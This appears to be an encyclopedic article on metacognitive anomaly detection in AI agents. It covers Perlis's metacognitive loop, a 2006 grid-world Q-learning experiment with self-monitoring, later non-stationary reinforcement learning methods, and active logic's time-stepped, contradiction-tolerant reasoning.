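# Metacognitive anomaly detection: building AI agents that notice when they are going wrong

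## Why systems carry on after something has gone wrong

Metacognitive anomaly detection is an approach to building artificial agents that monitor their own performance. Such an agent makes explicit predictions about the results of its actions and how well it should be doing, compares them with what happens, and treats a mismatch as a reason to reconsider. Metacognition is a term from psychology for thinking about one's own thinking. In artificial intelligence, the approach owes a great deal to Don Perlis of the University of Maryland, who worked on it from the late 1980s with Michael Anderson, Tim Oates, Darsana Josyula and others. They called their procedure the metacognitive loop.

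The group explained the need for it with two accidents. One happened in the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *The metacognitive loop I* (Anderson, Oates and colleagues, 2006) describes a vehicle that ran into a fence its sensors could not detect and kept trying to drive forward until someone had to shut it down to save the motors. The group's papers do not name the vehicle, but a likely match is a Caltech entry in the 2004 race. According to DARPA's results, reproduced in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem* (Nagle, 2004), that entry veered off course at mile 1.3, went through a fence and could not get back through it. The Los Angeles Times' *Contest Ends in Fall of the Machines* reports that it was a converted Chevy Tahoe nicknamed Bob, and that a safety team following behind disabled it.

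In the other accident, mission control commanded a satellite to turn and look at a distant star, which swung its communications dish away from Earth. The command sequence did not include an instruction to turn back, and the satellite could not receive one with its dish pointed away. Anderson and Perlis call the satellite lost in their 2005 essay, *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*. In the 2006 account, mission control waited months for the orbit to bring the dish back into a position where it could receive commands, so the loss may have been temporary.

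One simple expectation would have exposed each failure. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, gives the expectations that the vehicle should be moving forward and that the satellite should be receiving instructions. A designer could have written down both before the accidents, knowing only what kind of machine each was and without foreseeing a problem with a fence or a dish. The whole approach depends on this being possible.

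The usual alternative is to list the ways a system might fail and prepare for each, which Schmill, Oates and colleagues call defensive design in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*. They use the 2004 DARPA Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles, to show how hard this is. All fifteen vehicles had passed a mile-long qualifying course, but each then met a situation it was unprepared for, and none got much beyond mile 7 of the 142-mile route.

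### The vocabulary

Anderson and Perlis call the common weakness brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail badly in situations its designers did not foresee. A perturbation sets off such a failure. The term covers any change in the world or in the agent that affects the agent's performance, such as a sensor drifting out of calibration or a new obstacle on the road. Performance includes anything measurable about the agent's operation, from its average reward to the validity of its inferences. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to expected performance after a perturbation. Anderson and colleagues offered the term as a broader version of John McCarthy's "elaboration tolerance", which measures how easily a reasoning agent can add and delete axioms. The broader term also suits agents with wheels and trained components, which have more than axioms to alter.

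An expectation is an explicit prediction, about an action's result or the agent's own performance, that the agent can check. An anomaly is a mismatch between an expectation and what the agent observes, which makes it different from a perturbation. The fence was a perturbation, and the lack of forward movement would have been an anomaly if the vehicle had expected to move forward. It had no such expectation, so it detected nothing wrong.

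### A level that acts and a level that watches

To respond to an anomaly, a system needs a part that is separate from the part doing the task. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) describes such a division in human memory, between an object-level, where learning and remembering happen, and a meta-level, which contains a working model of the object-level. Monitoring sends information up to update that model, and control sends information down to start, continue or end an activity in the object-level. The paper compares control to speaking into a telephone handset, because the speaker learns nothing about the other end without also listening. A meta-level without control can't act on the information it has, and one without monitoring gets no feedback. The vehicle at the fence was roughly in the second position.

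Monitoring affects behaviour even when it is inaccurate. Nelson and Narens describe an experiment in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. They then recalled 49 per cent of the items. The students judged their own learning poorly, but they used those judgements to decide when to stop studying. For an AI agent, a rough monitor may be much better than none, but its errors will directly affect how the agent is controlled.

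Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, proposed a similar model for artificial agents, with a third level underneath. The agent acts in its environment at the ground level, reasons about which action to take at the object level, and monitors and controls that reasoning at the meta-level. Their simplest example is a planner that always has some plan ready and can improve it if given more time. The meta-level decides whether to keep planning or act by weighing the expected improvement against the expected loss from delay, and it can do this without checking the outside world.

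Schmill and colleagues place the metacognitive loop at the meta-level of this scheme and call the system it monitors the host. The loop doesn't quite fit the scheme, because it has to follow the host's reasoning and also read its sensors. To check forward progress, for example, it needs data on the vehicle's position. A strict reader might call that ordinary performance monitoring. The group used "metacognition" for both kinds of monitoring because a physical failure is often the only visible sign that one of the host's beliefs or plans is wrong.

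### The loop and its two claims

The loop has three steps. The agent notes an anomaly, assesses its seriousness, probable cause and the options for dealing with it, and guides a response into place. It then monitors the response and treats a failed repair as another anomaly. If the vehicle at the fence had run such a loop, it would have noted that its wheels were turning but its position was not changing. It might have attributed this to loose ground or to an obstacle its sensors could not detect. Either way, it could have backed off and tried another path, then called for help if that failed. Haidarian and colleagues remark that even small random movements would have been better than staying stuck.

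Haidarian and colleagues claim that a small set of general responses covers most failures. They list some: try again, ask for help, ignore the problem, make small random changes, confirm the data, check the equipment, start training, give up, shut down. They reason that the possible faults may be endless, but they disable a system in far fewer distinct ways, and there are fewer ways still of coping. On this view, people "muddle through" with a short repertoire of responses and modest background knowledge. Haidarian and colleagues also raise an objection: responses that fit almost any anomaly sound like the general common sense that machines lack, so relying on them may only replace one unsolved problem with another. They answer that the list is short and that a programmer can write each item on it as a procedure.

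That answer addresses the worry about whether anyone can build such a system, but it does less to show that the responses work. Coverage alone is easy to achieve, because "ask for help" applies to every failure. Perturbation tolerance, as the group defines it, requires a return to expected performance, so a vehicle that has parked itself and radioed its team has failed safely but not recovered. Anderson and colleagues would still count it as a significant improvement on existing systems if a machine moved itself to a safe state and called for help, which is understandable for a satellite. In 2008, Schmill and colleagues were still testing whether a general catalogue of failures is sufficient, which they described as their main scientific hypothesis.

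The group also claims that self-monitoring needs few resources. Anderson and colleagues compare it with three alternatives: ignoring the problem, building in every solution at the outset, and continually modelling a sizable portion of the world. The last is the most serious rival. They reject it because the world is vast and always changing, and nobody can say in advance which parts of it will matter. The agent is small by comparison, and its designers know its performance variables. They argue that any change in the world that matters will show up in those variables, so there is little reason to spend effort on the rest. The agent still has to look at the world when an anomaly calls for evidence, but by then it knows what to look for.

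Anderson and Perlis also insist that the loop stay simple and fast and avoid clever reasoning, so that it does not become a burden itself. If it works on a problem for too long without progress, it must treat the delay as an anomaly and abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help.

Monitoring oneself instead of the world has two weaknesses. First, as Anderson and colleagues point out, if conditions improve in a region the agent has learned to avoid, its performance does not change and it never discovers the opportunity. Second, performance drops only after something has gone wrong. Anderson and Perlis write of systems that follow their programming "over the proverbial cliff", and at a real cliff, an agent that expected only steady forward progress would notice nothing wrong until it reached the edge. Self-monitoring suits failures that leave the agent intact and able to try something else,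 as the fence did. Where the first mistake is fatal, the agent needs an expectation about something that happens earlier, and someone must have thought of that expectation in advance.

### From a logic of time to a general-purpose loop

The loop grew out of work on formal reasoning. Between 1988 and 1990, Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis developed step-logic, in which each inference takes one time step. Active logic, the family of logics that came out of it, lets an agent track time as it reasons and keep reasoning when its beliefs contradict each other. The group used these logics for planning against deadlines and then for dialogue. In 1999, David Traum and colleagues added this kind of reasoning to a program that controlled simulated trains in response to spoken-style commands. When a user rejected its choice of "the Boston train" and repeated the order, the original program sent the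 same train again. The new version interpreted the repetition as a sign that it had picked the wrong train and chose another. A later system, ALFRED, asked the user what an unfamiliar word meant instead of just reporting that it could not process the request.

In their 2005 essay, Anderson and Perlis identified the pattern these systems shared and described the metacognitive loop in full. If an agent records an expectation as a belief and then observes the opposite, the anomaly is a contradiction, which active logic could already detect. But the loop did not depend on a logic-based host, and the 2006 paper attached it to simple reward-driven learners in a grid world.

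The group had previously built each loop for a particular host system. In 2007, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues described a general-purpose version in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*. It reasons using three linked networks of concepts, for signs of trouble, kinds of failure and kinds of response. In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (2011), Cox and Perlis were still betting on a relatively small set of failures, a small set of recovery strategies, and a lightweight layer that maps failures to strategies.

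### The engineers' version

Engineers who build spacecraft and industrial plants use a practice called fault detection, isolation and recovery, whose three parts correspond to note, assess and guide. Detection typically compares sensor readings with what a model of the healthy system predicts. Isolation traces the discrepancy to a component, and recovery switches to a backup or changes how the controller works. Schmill and colleagues cite the literature on this practice as related work.

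Fault isolation and the metacognitive loop differ mainly in what the designer has to know beforehand. Fault isolation usually relies on a model of known faults, such as a valve that can stick or a gyroscope that can drift, each of which leaves a recognisable trace. The metacognitive loop is meant to need only much more abstract categories, such as "a sensor has failed" or "the agent's model of the world is out of date", which it matches to general remedies. It also covers beliefs, plans and learning procedures, which a fault engineer would not normally regard as components, and it can order retraining as a remedy.

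The line is not sharp. Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which starts a programmed recovery when no command has arrived for a set period. The timer builds in the expectation that commands will keep arriving, which the satellite in the story lacked, and engineers developed it without any theory of metacognition. Whether the loop is new therefore depends on how general it is, and on whether abstract diagnosis leads to repairs specific enough to work.

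### Why the question returns with language models

The agents now in wide use are built differently. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes one as a language model plus a harness, the ordinary code wrapped around the model. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. The harness assembles the model's input, processes its answers, runs the tools and tracks the state of the task. It repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is complete, with no person guiding each step.

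Such an agent is far less brittle, in the old sense, than the systems of 2004. Schmill and colleagues objected to learning as a cure for brittleness because a learning system improves only in the situations for which its designers built it. A broadly trained model has learned from a much wider range of situations, and when a tool returns an error message, it can often read the message and try something else. It has more difficulty when an error produces no message. Suppose an agent is repairing a program but edits a copy of a file, and the program never loads that copy. Every edit succeeds, but the tests keep failing exactly as before, and the agent keeps editing. This is the same problem as in the fence example, except that the evidence is already in the agent's input, as test results that never change.

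In Cox and Raja's terms, the files and tools belong to the ground level, and the model's choice of the next step belongs to the object level. The basic cycle of reasoning, acting and observing requires nothing at the meta-level. It returns observations to the model, but an observation can only be an anomaly relative to an expectation, and the cycle doesn't require the agent to state one before it acts. A developer can add that requirement in the harness or in the model's instructions. The designers of the older hosts could often write the expectations themselves, because they knew what each action was supposed to do. For an agent that may face almost any task, many of the expectations have to come from another source. The grid-world learners of 2006 had one such source, their own record of past rewards.

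## The loop worked through on a learner whose rewards change

In a stable world, rewards repeat, so an agent can form expectations from its past rewards. An agent that has collected 10 points from the same square a hundred times can expect 10 points on its next visit, without a designer having to specify that expectation. Anderson and colleagues built their 2006 experiment on this idea, using an agent simple enough for a reader to follow the whole procedure, from the first surprising reward to the repair.

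### How the agent learns

The agent moves around an 8-by-8 grid, one square at a time, in four directions. Two opposite corners hold rewards, which may be negative. When the agent reaches one, it receives the reward and reappears on a random square elsewhere.

It learns by Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards instead of from examples or instructions. The agent keeps a table with a number, the Q-value, for each move it could make from each square. The Q-value estimates how much reward the move will eventually lead to, and rewards count for less the further off they are. All the values start at zero. After every move the agent revises one of them:

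Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)]

Here s is the square the agent was on, a is the move it made, r is the reward it received, if any, and s′ is the square it landed on. The term max Q(s′, b) is the value of the best move from s′. The discount γ was 0.9, so each step of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth. The learning rate α was 0.5, so each update closes half the gap between the agent's old estimate and the new evidence. The agent's policy is to make the highest-valued move from each square. It follows this policy most of the time, but with a probability of 0.05, the exploration rate, it makes a random move and so keeps learning about the alternatives.

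The part in brackets already compares an expectation with an outcome. Plain Q-learning therefore responds to surprises, but it corrects one entry at a time and has no way to detect that the whole table is out of date, so recovery can be slow. Suppose a corner that used to give a reward of 10 now gives −10. The move into the corner had a value of 10, and one bad visit cuts it to 10 + 0.5 × (−10 − 10) = 0, assuming no later rewards count. But from a square two moves away, heading for the corner still has a value of about 9. The agent moves away and then comes back, and each trip lowers the values only a little.

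The opposite change is harder to discover. If a corner's reward changes from -10 to +10, the agent's policy still steers it away, so it can find the improvement only through a random move. Even from an adjacent square, the chance of randomly moving into the corner is 0.05 divided by four possible moves, or one in eighty.

### Measuring the change

In each run the agent made 10,000 moves, enough to learn a very good but imperfect policy. The rewards then changed abruptly, and the agent made 10,000 more moves. The pairs of rewards included 10 and −10, 25 and 5, 35 and 15, and 19 and 21. Combining them gave 22 distinct changes, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. They measured performance as the agent's average reward per move divided by the average an ideal policy would earn. An agent that makes some moves at random can't reach the perfect score of 1.

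They also scored the degree of each change:

D = T/16 + 3V⁺ + V⁻

T is the number of squares from which the agent should now head for the other corner. V⁺ counts rewards that turn from negative to positive, and V⁻ counts those that turn from positive to negative. Rewards that turn positive have a weight of 3 because the agent is so unlikely to find them. Swapping 10 and −10 changes which corner the agent should head for on all 64 squares and changes both signs, so it scores 4 + 3 + 1 = 8. Swapping 19 and 21 scores 0 because the agent should keep doing what it did before.

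The formula is rough. For example, changing the rewards from 10 and −10 to 25 and 5 scores 3, even though the agent should keep heading for the same corner. Still, the score tracked difficulty fairly well. The standard learner tended to do worse after changes with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.85.

### Five ways to monitor the learner

Anderson and colleagues began with the simplest version of the loop they could think of. After three unexpected rewards in a row, the agent discards its table and learns from scratch. With this "simple" monitor, the agent recovers about equally well whatever the change, because it keeps nothing from before the change that could mislead it. The monitor has trouble with changes of sign, though. Once a good corner turns bad, the agent stops going there after a visit or two, so the third unexpected reward may take a long time to occur. The monitor also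 overreacts to small changes. When rewards of 19 and 21 swap places, the agent discards a table that was nearly right.

The "sensitive" monitor addresses the first problem by adding two expectations, one about the time between rewards and one about the average reward per move. An anomaly can now be an unexpected reward, a gap of three times the usual length, or an average that has dropped to 85 per cent of what the agent expects. The agent can notice that rewards have stopped arriving without revisiting the corner. But ordinary fluctuations also trigger the monitor, and in some runs the agent went through three or four policies after a single change. The rewards had no noise, so these fluctuations must have come from the agent's random moves and random starting squares.

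Two other versions used the sensitive monitor's detection method but responded by raising the agent's exploration rate from 0.05 to 0.8 instead of discarding the table. The "steady" version kept the rate at 0.8 for 2,000 moves and then dropped it back to 0.05, while the "decaying" version lowered it gradually to 0.05 over the same period.

The "sophisticated" monitor chooses between the two responses. It waits for three anomalies, scores the severity of each and adds up the scores. A late reward scores 2, and so does an average below 80 per cent of the expected level. An unexpected reward scores as follows:

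- 4 if it was negative and is now positive
- 4 if it was positive and is now negative, and the agent had expected more from it than from its average reward, or 2 if it had not
- 3 if its sign is the same, but an above-average reward has lost more than a quarter of its value
- 1 for any other unexpected value

If the total exceeds 7, the agent discards its policy. Otherwise it raises its exploration rate by a tenth of the total and lets the rate decay over 2,000 moves.

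Suppose the agent reaches its best corner and loses 10 points instead of gaining 10, which scores 4. It then goes three times longer than usual without a reward, which scores 2, and later its average falls below 80 per cent, which scores another 2. The total is 8, so the agent starts again from an empty table. If instead one reward comes late (2) and two others are slightly smaller than expected (1 each), the total is 4. The agent then keeps its table and raises its exploration rate by 0.4, to 0.45.

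Under this rule, late rewards and low averages can add up to at most 6, so the agent discards its policy only if it also encounters a reward of surprising value. It tends to miss such a reward when a corner it avoids has improved. After some of the most drastic changes, the sophisticated monitor did worse than the sensitive one, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to this kind of partial information. They suggest having the agent explore particular squares, or all of them, regardless of its policy.

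The sophisticated monitor also has two safeguards against overreaction. The first, damping, makes it ignore further anomalies of either kind for 50 moves after a late reward or a low average. Without damping, one bad patch could produce all three anomalies, since an average that is low on one move is usually still low on the next. The second is a waiting period of 2,000 moves after any response, during which the monitor does nothing so that the repair has time to work. Both responses make performance worse before they make it better, and without the wait, the monitor could easily mistake that dip for a new problem.

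### What the monitors gained

| Learner | Average after the change (10,000 moves) | Last 2,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 0.530 | 0.60 |
| Simple | 0.545 | not reported |
| Sensitive | 0.546 | 0.64 |
| Steady exploration | 0.510 | 0.70 |
| Decaying exploration | 0.526 | 0.66 |
| Sophisticated | 0.567 | not reported |

The best monitor improved on standard Q-learning by a modest 7 per cent on average, but the results varied widely. When rewards of 10 and −10 changed places, even the simple monitor produced a dramatic improvement, because starting again was much faster than unlearning the old table. When 19 and 21 changed places, an agent with the same monitor fell well behind the standard learner while it relearned what it had just thrown away. Across all the changes, the simple monitor's advantage grew with the degree of change, with a correlation of 0.79. The 7 per cent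 average therefore depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. Monitoring would help more where rewards change drastically than where they change slightly, because with small changes, needless repairs can do more harm than the useful ones do good.

Steady exploration has the worst average overall but the best at the end of the run. For a fifth of the measured period, the agent spent four out of five turns on random moves, which earn little. This made the agent's table much more accurate, but it could exploit that only afterwards. The results imply an average of about 0.46 over the first 8,000 moves, against 0.51 for the standard learner. By the end of the run, steady exploration was ahead by 0.10 per move, and if that lead had lasted, another 2,000 moves would have made up the whole deficit. So whether steady exploration is the worst response or one of the best depends on how long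 the agent has left to benefit from it, which none of the monitors took into account.

Q-learning also doesn't strictly need a monitor, since it never stops learning or exploring and will adapt eventually. Anderson and colleagues argue that monitoring matters more for systems with fixed policies and for those in which random moves are unacceptable. A system that does not adjust by itself will keep performing badly until something prompts a repair.

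### How far to trust the result

The paper reports significance levels below 0.01 for both of its correlations, but no standard deviations, confidence intervals or tests for the averages. The difference between 0.545 and 0.546 is therefore no reason to prefer the sensitive monitor to the simple one. The gap between 0.530 and 0.567 comes from 440 runs of each learner and is less likely to be chance, but readers can't check how much the runs varied.

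A more serious problem is that we can't tell from the experiment how much the assessment step contributed, because the sophisticated monitor differs from the sensitive one in several ways. Besides scoring severity, it has damping, a waiting period and a slightly lower threshold for poor performance. The sensitive monitor's main fault was that it discarded policies too often. Adding only a waiting period might have fixed much of that, but the experiment did not include such a version. Anderson and colleagues may still be right to conclude that noting, assessing and responding differently to anomalies works better than ignoring them or always responding in the same way.

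The setting also favored the monitors. Each run had only one change, so the experiment did not expose the drawback of a waiting period, which is that the agent can take up to 2,000 moves to respond to a second change. The rewards were noiseless, so an unexpected reward always meant that the world had changed. With noisy rewards, three unexpected rewards in a row might be due to chance. The researchers saw no reason in principle why the agent could not use a statistical model of each reward instead of a single number, but they did not test one here. They also set every threshold by hand and evaluated each monitor on the same grid and changes they had used to develop it.

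Finally, the only baseline was standard Q-learning, which can't detect changes. The experiment therefore shows that a learner with a detector can beat one without, but not that the metacognitive loop is better than other detectors. At least one other was available, RL-CD, which *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (da Silva, Basso and colleagues, 2006) introduced that same year. An agent using RL-CD builds several models of its environment and acts on the one that currently predicts best. When they all predict badly, it starts a new one.

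### What later learners do about the same problem

Much of the later work on this problem, known as non-stationary reinforcement learning, is about finding alternatives to discarding the table. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) introduces Context Q-learning, in which the agent keeps a separate table for each environment. It runs a statistical test on recent states and rewards, and switches tables when the test detects a change. With one change halfway through 2,000 steps, Context Q-learning collected an average reward of 365.6 (standard deviation 64), compared with 287.4 (standard deviation 69) for ordinary Q-learning. RL-CD collected only 91.3 and created more than four models in response to the single change. When the environment alternated between two versions, Context Q-learning's lead over ordinary Q-learning was proportionally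 smaller, at 946 to 867, though stored tables ought to help most in this case. The method also requires the agent to know the order of the environments in advance.

*Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (de la Rosa, Dusparic and Cardozo, 2026) describes the closest modern counterpart to the 2006 experiment. The goal moved between opposite corners of a 9 by 9 grid every 300 episodes, where an episode is one attempt to reach it. The learner, MORPHIN, adds up the differences between each episode's reward and the running average, and reports a change when the sum passes a threshold. It then raises exploration to the maximum and lets it decay, but keeps its table. It also raises the learning rate when the bracketed error in the update rule is large, so the entries that are most wrong change fastest. Over 1,000 runs, MORPHIN averaged 23,292 steps to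 complete 1,500 episodes, compared with 40,684 for ordinary Q-learning. Unlike the 2006 results, these were reported with their spread and a significance test.

MORPHIN's response is similar to the decaying exploration that produced no overall gain in the 2006 study. Its variable learning rate may explain some of the difference in results, but the experiment did not test that separately. Like the 2006 study, the experiment used hand-tuned thresholds and included no competing method with a change detector.

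Learning faster after a surprise is also the wrong response if the feedback is unreliable. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) describes an agent that does roughly the opposite of MORPHIN. The agent monitors the stability of its own learning, restrains learning when it becomes unstable, and relaxes the restraint as trust recovers. To choose between the two responses, an agent has to decide whether a surprise comes from a changed world or from bad data. The 2006 agent never had to decide this because its rewards were noiseless.

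Steady exploration raised the question of whether an agent has enough time left to recover the reward it gives up during a repair. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025) address this in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that compares two forecasts for the rest of the run. If it carries on, it expects to keep earning its current reward. If it restarts, it expects one period at the low reward it earned while first learning, then its best past reward in every later period. Suppose it now earns 40 per period, earned 20 while learning and has earned 100 at best. With one period left, it expects 40 from carrying on and 20 from restarting, so it carries on. With two left, it expects 80 from carrying on and 120 from restarting, so it restarts.

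Nonaka and colleagues combined this rule with a partial restart. Instead of resetting the whole table, the agent raises each value by the most that the change could have added to it, which requires a known limit on how much the world can change. They measured dynamic regret, the reward an agent misses compared with the best policy at each point. In one environment with abrupt changes, the combination had 45 per cent less dynamic regret than a learner that restarts on a fixed schedule, and in another it had 74 per cent less, though they ran only five trials of each. Like the original loop, their rule misses changes that don't reduce the agent's reward.

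MORPHIN had a similar problem in a traffic light simulation. It detected an increase in traffic but missed a later decrease, because the new rewards fell within the range of earlier rewards. To detect changes for the better, an agent has to explore beyond where its policy would normally take it.

One way to do this is to look only when there is reason for suspicion. In 2019, Padakandla and colleagues tested an earlier strategy with two thresholds. When the evidence of a change passes the lower threshold, the agent chooses the actions that best reveal whether the change is real, even if they earn less. It adopts a new policy only when the evidence passes the upper threshold. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change*, a 2023 paper, applies the same trade-off between quick detection and immediate reward to Q-learning. The thresholds are hard to set. In the 2019 tests, an agent using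 one pair of thresholds detected 80 per cent of the changes in a problem with five states and five actions, but none when there were eight of each.

The other way is to check for changes on a regular schedule. *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) sets aside some episodes purely for detection. In these episodes the agent acts at random, and a statistical test checks for any shift in the rewards and movements it observes. The learner never trains on this data. If the test finds a change, the learner starts again from nothing, much as it did under the simple monitor of 2006. Over 50,000 episodes on ten benchmarks, with an average of up to 659 changes, DARLING collected more reward than every method it was compared with.

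They also proved that, in the worst case, the minimum loss for any such learner grows with the square root of the number of changes, so four times as many changes roughly double that minimum. In theory, DARLING comes close to this limit if the changes are far enough apart and random moves reach every state often enough. The experiments broke those conditions in almost every case, so the guarantee doesn't cover DARLING's good results there.

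Gerogiannis and colleagues also examined MASTER, the earlier method with the best theoretical guarantees for learners that don't know how often the world will change. They found an error in its proof and calculated that, even in their simplest grid-like setting, its alarm could not go off until the agent had completed more than 10¹⁹ episodes. The sensitive monitor of 2006 raised too many alarms, but its designers could see that from a few runs. An alarm that never goes off looks the same as a working alarm in a world that hasn't changed, so finding the fault requires changing the world on purpose.

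## Active logic: reasoning that takes time and survives contradiction

The grid-world learners stored their expectations as numbers. An agent that reasons in sentences can store them as beliefs, such as "at two o'clock I will be at the airport". If it is still stuck in traffic at two o'clock, it will believe both that it is at the airport and that it is not. The anomaly is then a contradiction between a sentence and its negation, which a program can find by comparing symbols. Classical logic handles both the passage of time and contradictions badly.

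Classical logic defines which conclusions follow from a set of premises and ignores how long it takes to reach them. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, picture theorems dropping one by one into a tray, while the logician studies only the final, full tray. An agent built on this model believes every consequence of its beliefs at once, which no real reasoner does. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, give the example of Andrew Wiles, who accepted axioms that imply Fermat's Last Theorem but did not know the theorem was true until he finished his proof. The time also matters because some beliefs, such as "it is now 3 p.m.", become false while the agent is still using them.

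In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction. Suppose an agent believes both P and ¬P ("not P"). From P it can infer "P or Q" for any Q, and since ¬P rules out P, Q follows. The agent in traffic could therefore prove that it has missed its flight, that it hasn't, and any unrelated claim. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the swamping problem. It also ruins any attempt at repair, because the agent can prove the negation of every clue about what went wrong. A logic in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement is called paraconsistent, and active logic is one of these.

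### One step at a time

The time step that each inference takes is very short: the University of Maryland's *Technical Introduction to Active Logic* suggests perhaps a tenth of a second, about the time people need for an elementary mental task. At every step the agent applies its rules to the beliefs it held at the previous step, and a belief survives only if some rule carries it forward or produces it again. Active logic has no official list of rules, but these are typical:

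| Rule | Beliefs at step t | Result at step t+1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Now(t) | Now(t+1) |
| Inheritance | P, but not ¬P | P |
| Timed modus ponens | P and "if P then Q", but not the negation of either | Q |
| Contradiction | P and ¬P | Contra(P, t) |
| Positive introspection | P | "I believed P at t" |
| Negative introspection | no P | "I did not believe P at t" |

Inheritance has one built-in exception, Now(t), so the agent never believes it is two different times at once. When P and ¬P occur together, neither meets the condition for inheritance, so both drop out at the next step. The Contra record stays, because it remains true that the agent contradicted itself at step t. The agent can reason further from that record while the rest of its thinking continues.

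Negative introspection takes little computation because the agent only looks through a finite list. This makes it practical to reason by default, which means assuming something when there is no evidence against it. Many formal theories of default reasoning allow an assumption only if it is consistent with everything the agent believes, and checking that could mean searching for a proof indefinitely. An active-logic agent checks only whether it has already concluded the opposite. It will therefore sometimes adopt an assumption that its other beliefs rule out, and will have to withdraw that assumption when it finds the contradiction.

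The look-up always checks the agent's beliefs from the previous step, because adding "I don't believe P" to the set being checked would change that set. The agent also can't record every sentence it doesn't believe, since there are infinitely many and Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis wanted a finite number of beliefs at every step. It therefore records its ignorance only of sentences that already appear as parts of its beliefs. For example, if it believes "if it is raining, the road is wet", it can notice that it has not concluded that the road is wet.

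The clock rule lets an agent act at the right moment. Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues, in *Active Logics*, describe a robot with a rule that it should eat lunch at noon, and Purang (2001) uses a similar one. Suppose that lunch is twenty minutes' walk away, so the agent has the rule "if it is now 11:40, leave". With steps of one minute, its beliefs would develop like this:

| Step | Beliefs |
|---|---|
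| 11:39 | Now(11:39); if Now(11:40) then Leave |
| 11:40 | Now(11:40); if Now(11:40) then Leave |
| 11:41 | Now(11:41); if Now(11:40) then Leave; Leave |

The rule has no effect before 11:40 because its condition is not yet among the agent's beliefs. The agent reaches the conclusion one step late, a delay of one minute here and a tenth of a second with more realistic steps. An ordinary logic of time can prove that the agent should leave at 11:40, but the theorem is equally true at nine in the morning, so the agent can't learn from it that it is now 11:40. In the group's software, ALMA (the active logic machine), a conclusion of a special form starts an action outside the reasoner, so the agent would set off as soon as it derived "Leave".

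### A belief contradicted by an observation

The airport example comes from *Time-Situated Agency*, by Anderson, Josyula and colleagues. Let A stand for "I am at the airport", and suppose the agent expected to arrive by step 50 and planned to check in on arrival.

| Step | What the agent adds | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Now(50) | The agent already believes "if Now(50) then A" and "if A then check in" |
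| 51 | A, ¬A | The expectation becomes a belief, and an observation contradicts it |
| 52 | Contra(A, 51) | Both A and ¬A drop out, and the agent does not conclude that it should check in |
| 53 | ¬A | A repair rule reinstates the observation |

The logic takes the agent only as far as step 52. For the last step, the agent also needs a rule from the designer, such as "when an observation contradicts an expectation, believe the observation", and a record of where each belief came from. In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) propose keeping such a record by tagging beliefs as observed or inferred, so that the agent can favour observation.

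In their own, harder example, an agent is told that Tweety is a bird and infers that Tweety flies. It then observes that Tweety is an ostrich and infers that Tweety doesn't fly. Both conclusions are inferences, so the agent can't choose between them by their tags alone. It also has to consider what each conclusion is based on and know that a rule about ostriches should override a rule about birds in general.

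In the 1990 version, P and ¬P remain for one more step while the agent records the contradiction, and the agent can still use them as premises during that step. The agent in traffic would conclude at step 52 that it should check in, and it would keep that conclusion even after dropping A. The 2008 version of modus ponens prevents this, but it can't undo conclusions that the agent drew before the contradiction appeared. A full repair therefore also has to discard everything that depended on the failed expectation.

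Some contradictions resolve without a repair rule. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis show this with a puzzle about an agent that reasons, "If I had a brother, I would know it." Its rule is that if it did not believe a moment ago that it has a brother, it has none. Suppose it also believes that its parents have two sons, and that this means it has a brother. After one step it infers that it has a brother, and also notes that it did not believe so a moment earlier. After two steps it uses that note to infer that it has no brother. After three steps it records the contradiction. After four it drops both conclusions, but in the same step it again infers that it has a brother, because it still believes its parents have two sons. The opposite conclusion does not return, because it depended on the agent's ignorance a moment ago, and the agent is no longer ignorant.

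This success depends on how the designer words the rule. It could be "if it is now t and I did not believe at t−1 that I have a brother, then I have none" or "if it is now t, then if I did not believe at t−1 that I have a brother, I have none". The two are equivalent in classical logic, but from the second the agent can derive the part after "it is now t" and keep it as a separate belief. That belief refers to a fixed past moment when the agent did not believe it had a brother, so the agent keeps concluding "I have no brother" indefinitely. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this a dangling time parameter. They avoided it by using the first wording and left a general solution for later.

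In other cases, both sides of a contradiction have lasting support. Dropping the two sentences then achieves little, because the agent derives them again at the next step. Anderson, Josyula and colleagues conclude that dropping them is a reasonable start but often not enough. The agent has to go back through its inference history and decide which of the original beliefs to give up.

### Planning against a deadline

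The clock rule also lets an agent count its own thinking as time spent on a task. Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues built a planner on this principle in *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then*. If the deadline is d, the agent has d − Now steps left for planning and acting together, and each planning step uses one. In their standard example, Nell is tied to the railway tracks and Dudley has to work out how to save her before the train arrives. In their more familiar exam example, a student who spends too long on strategy may solve a problem in her head but have no time to write down the solution.

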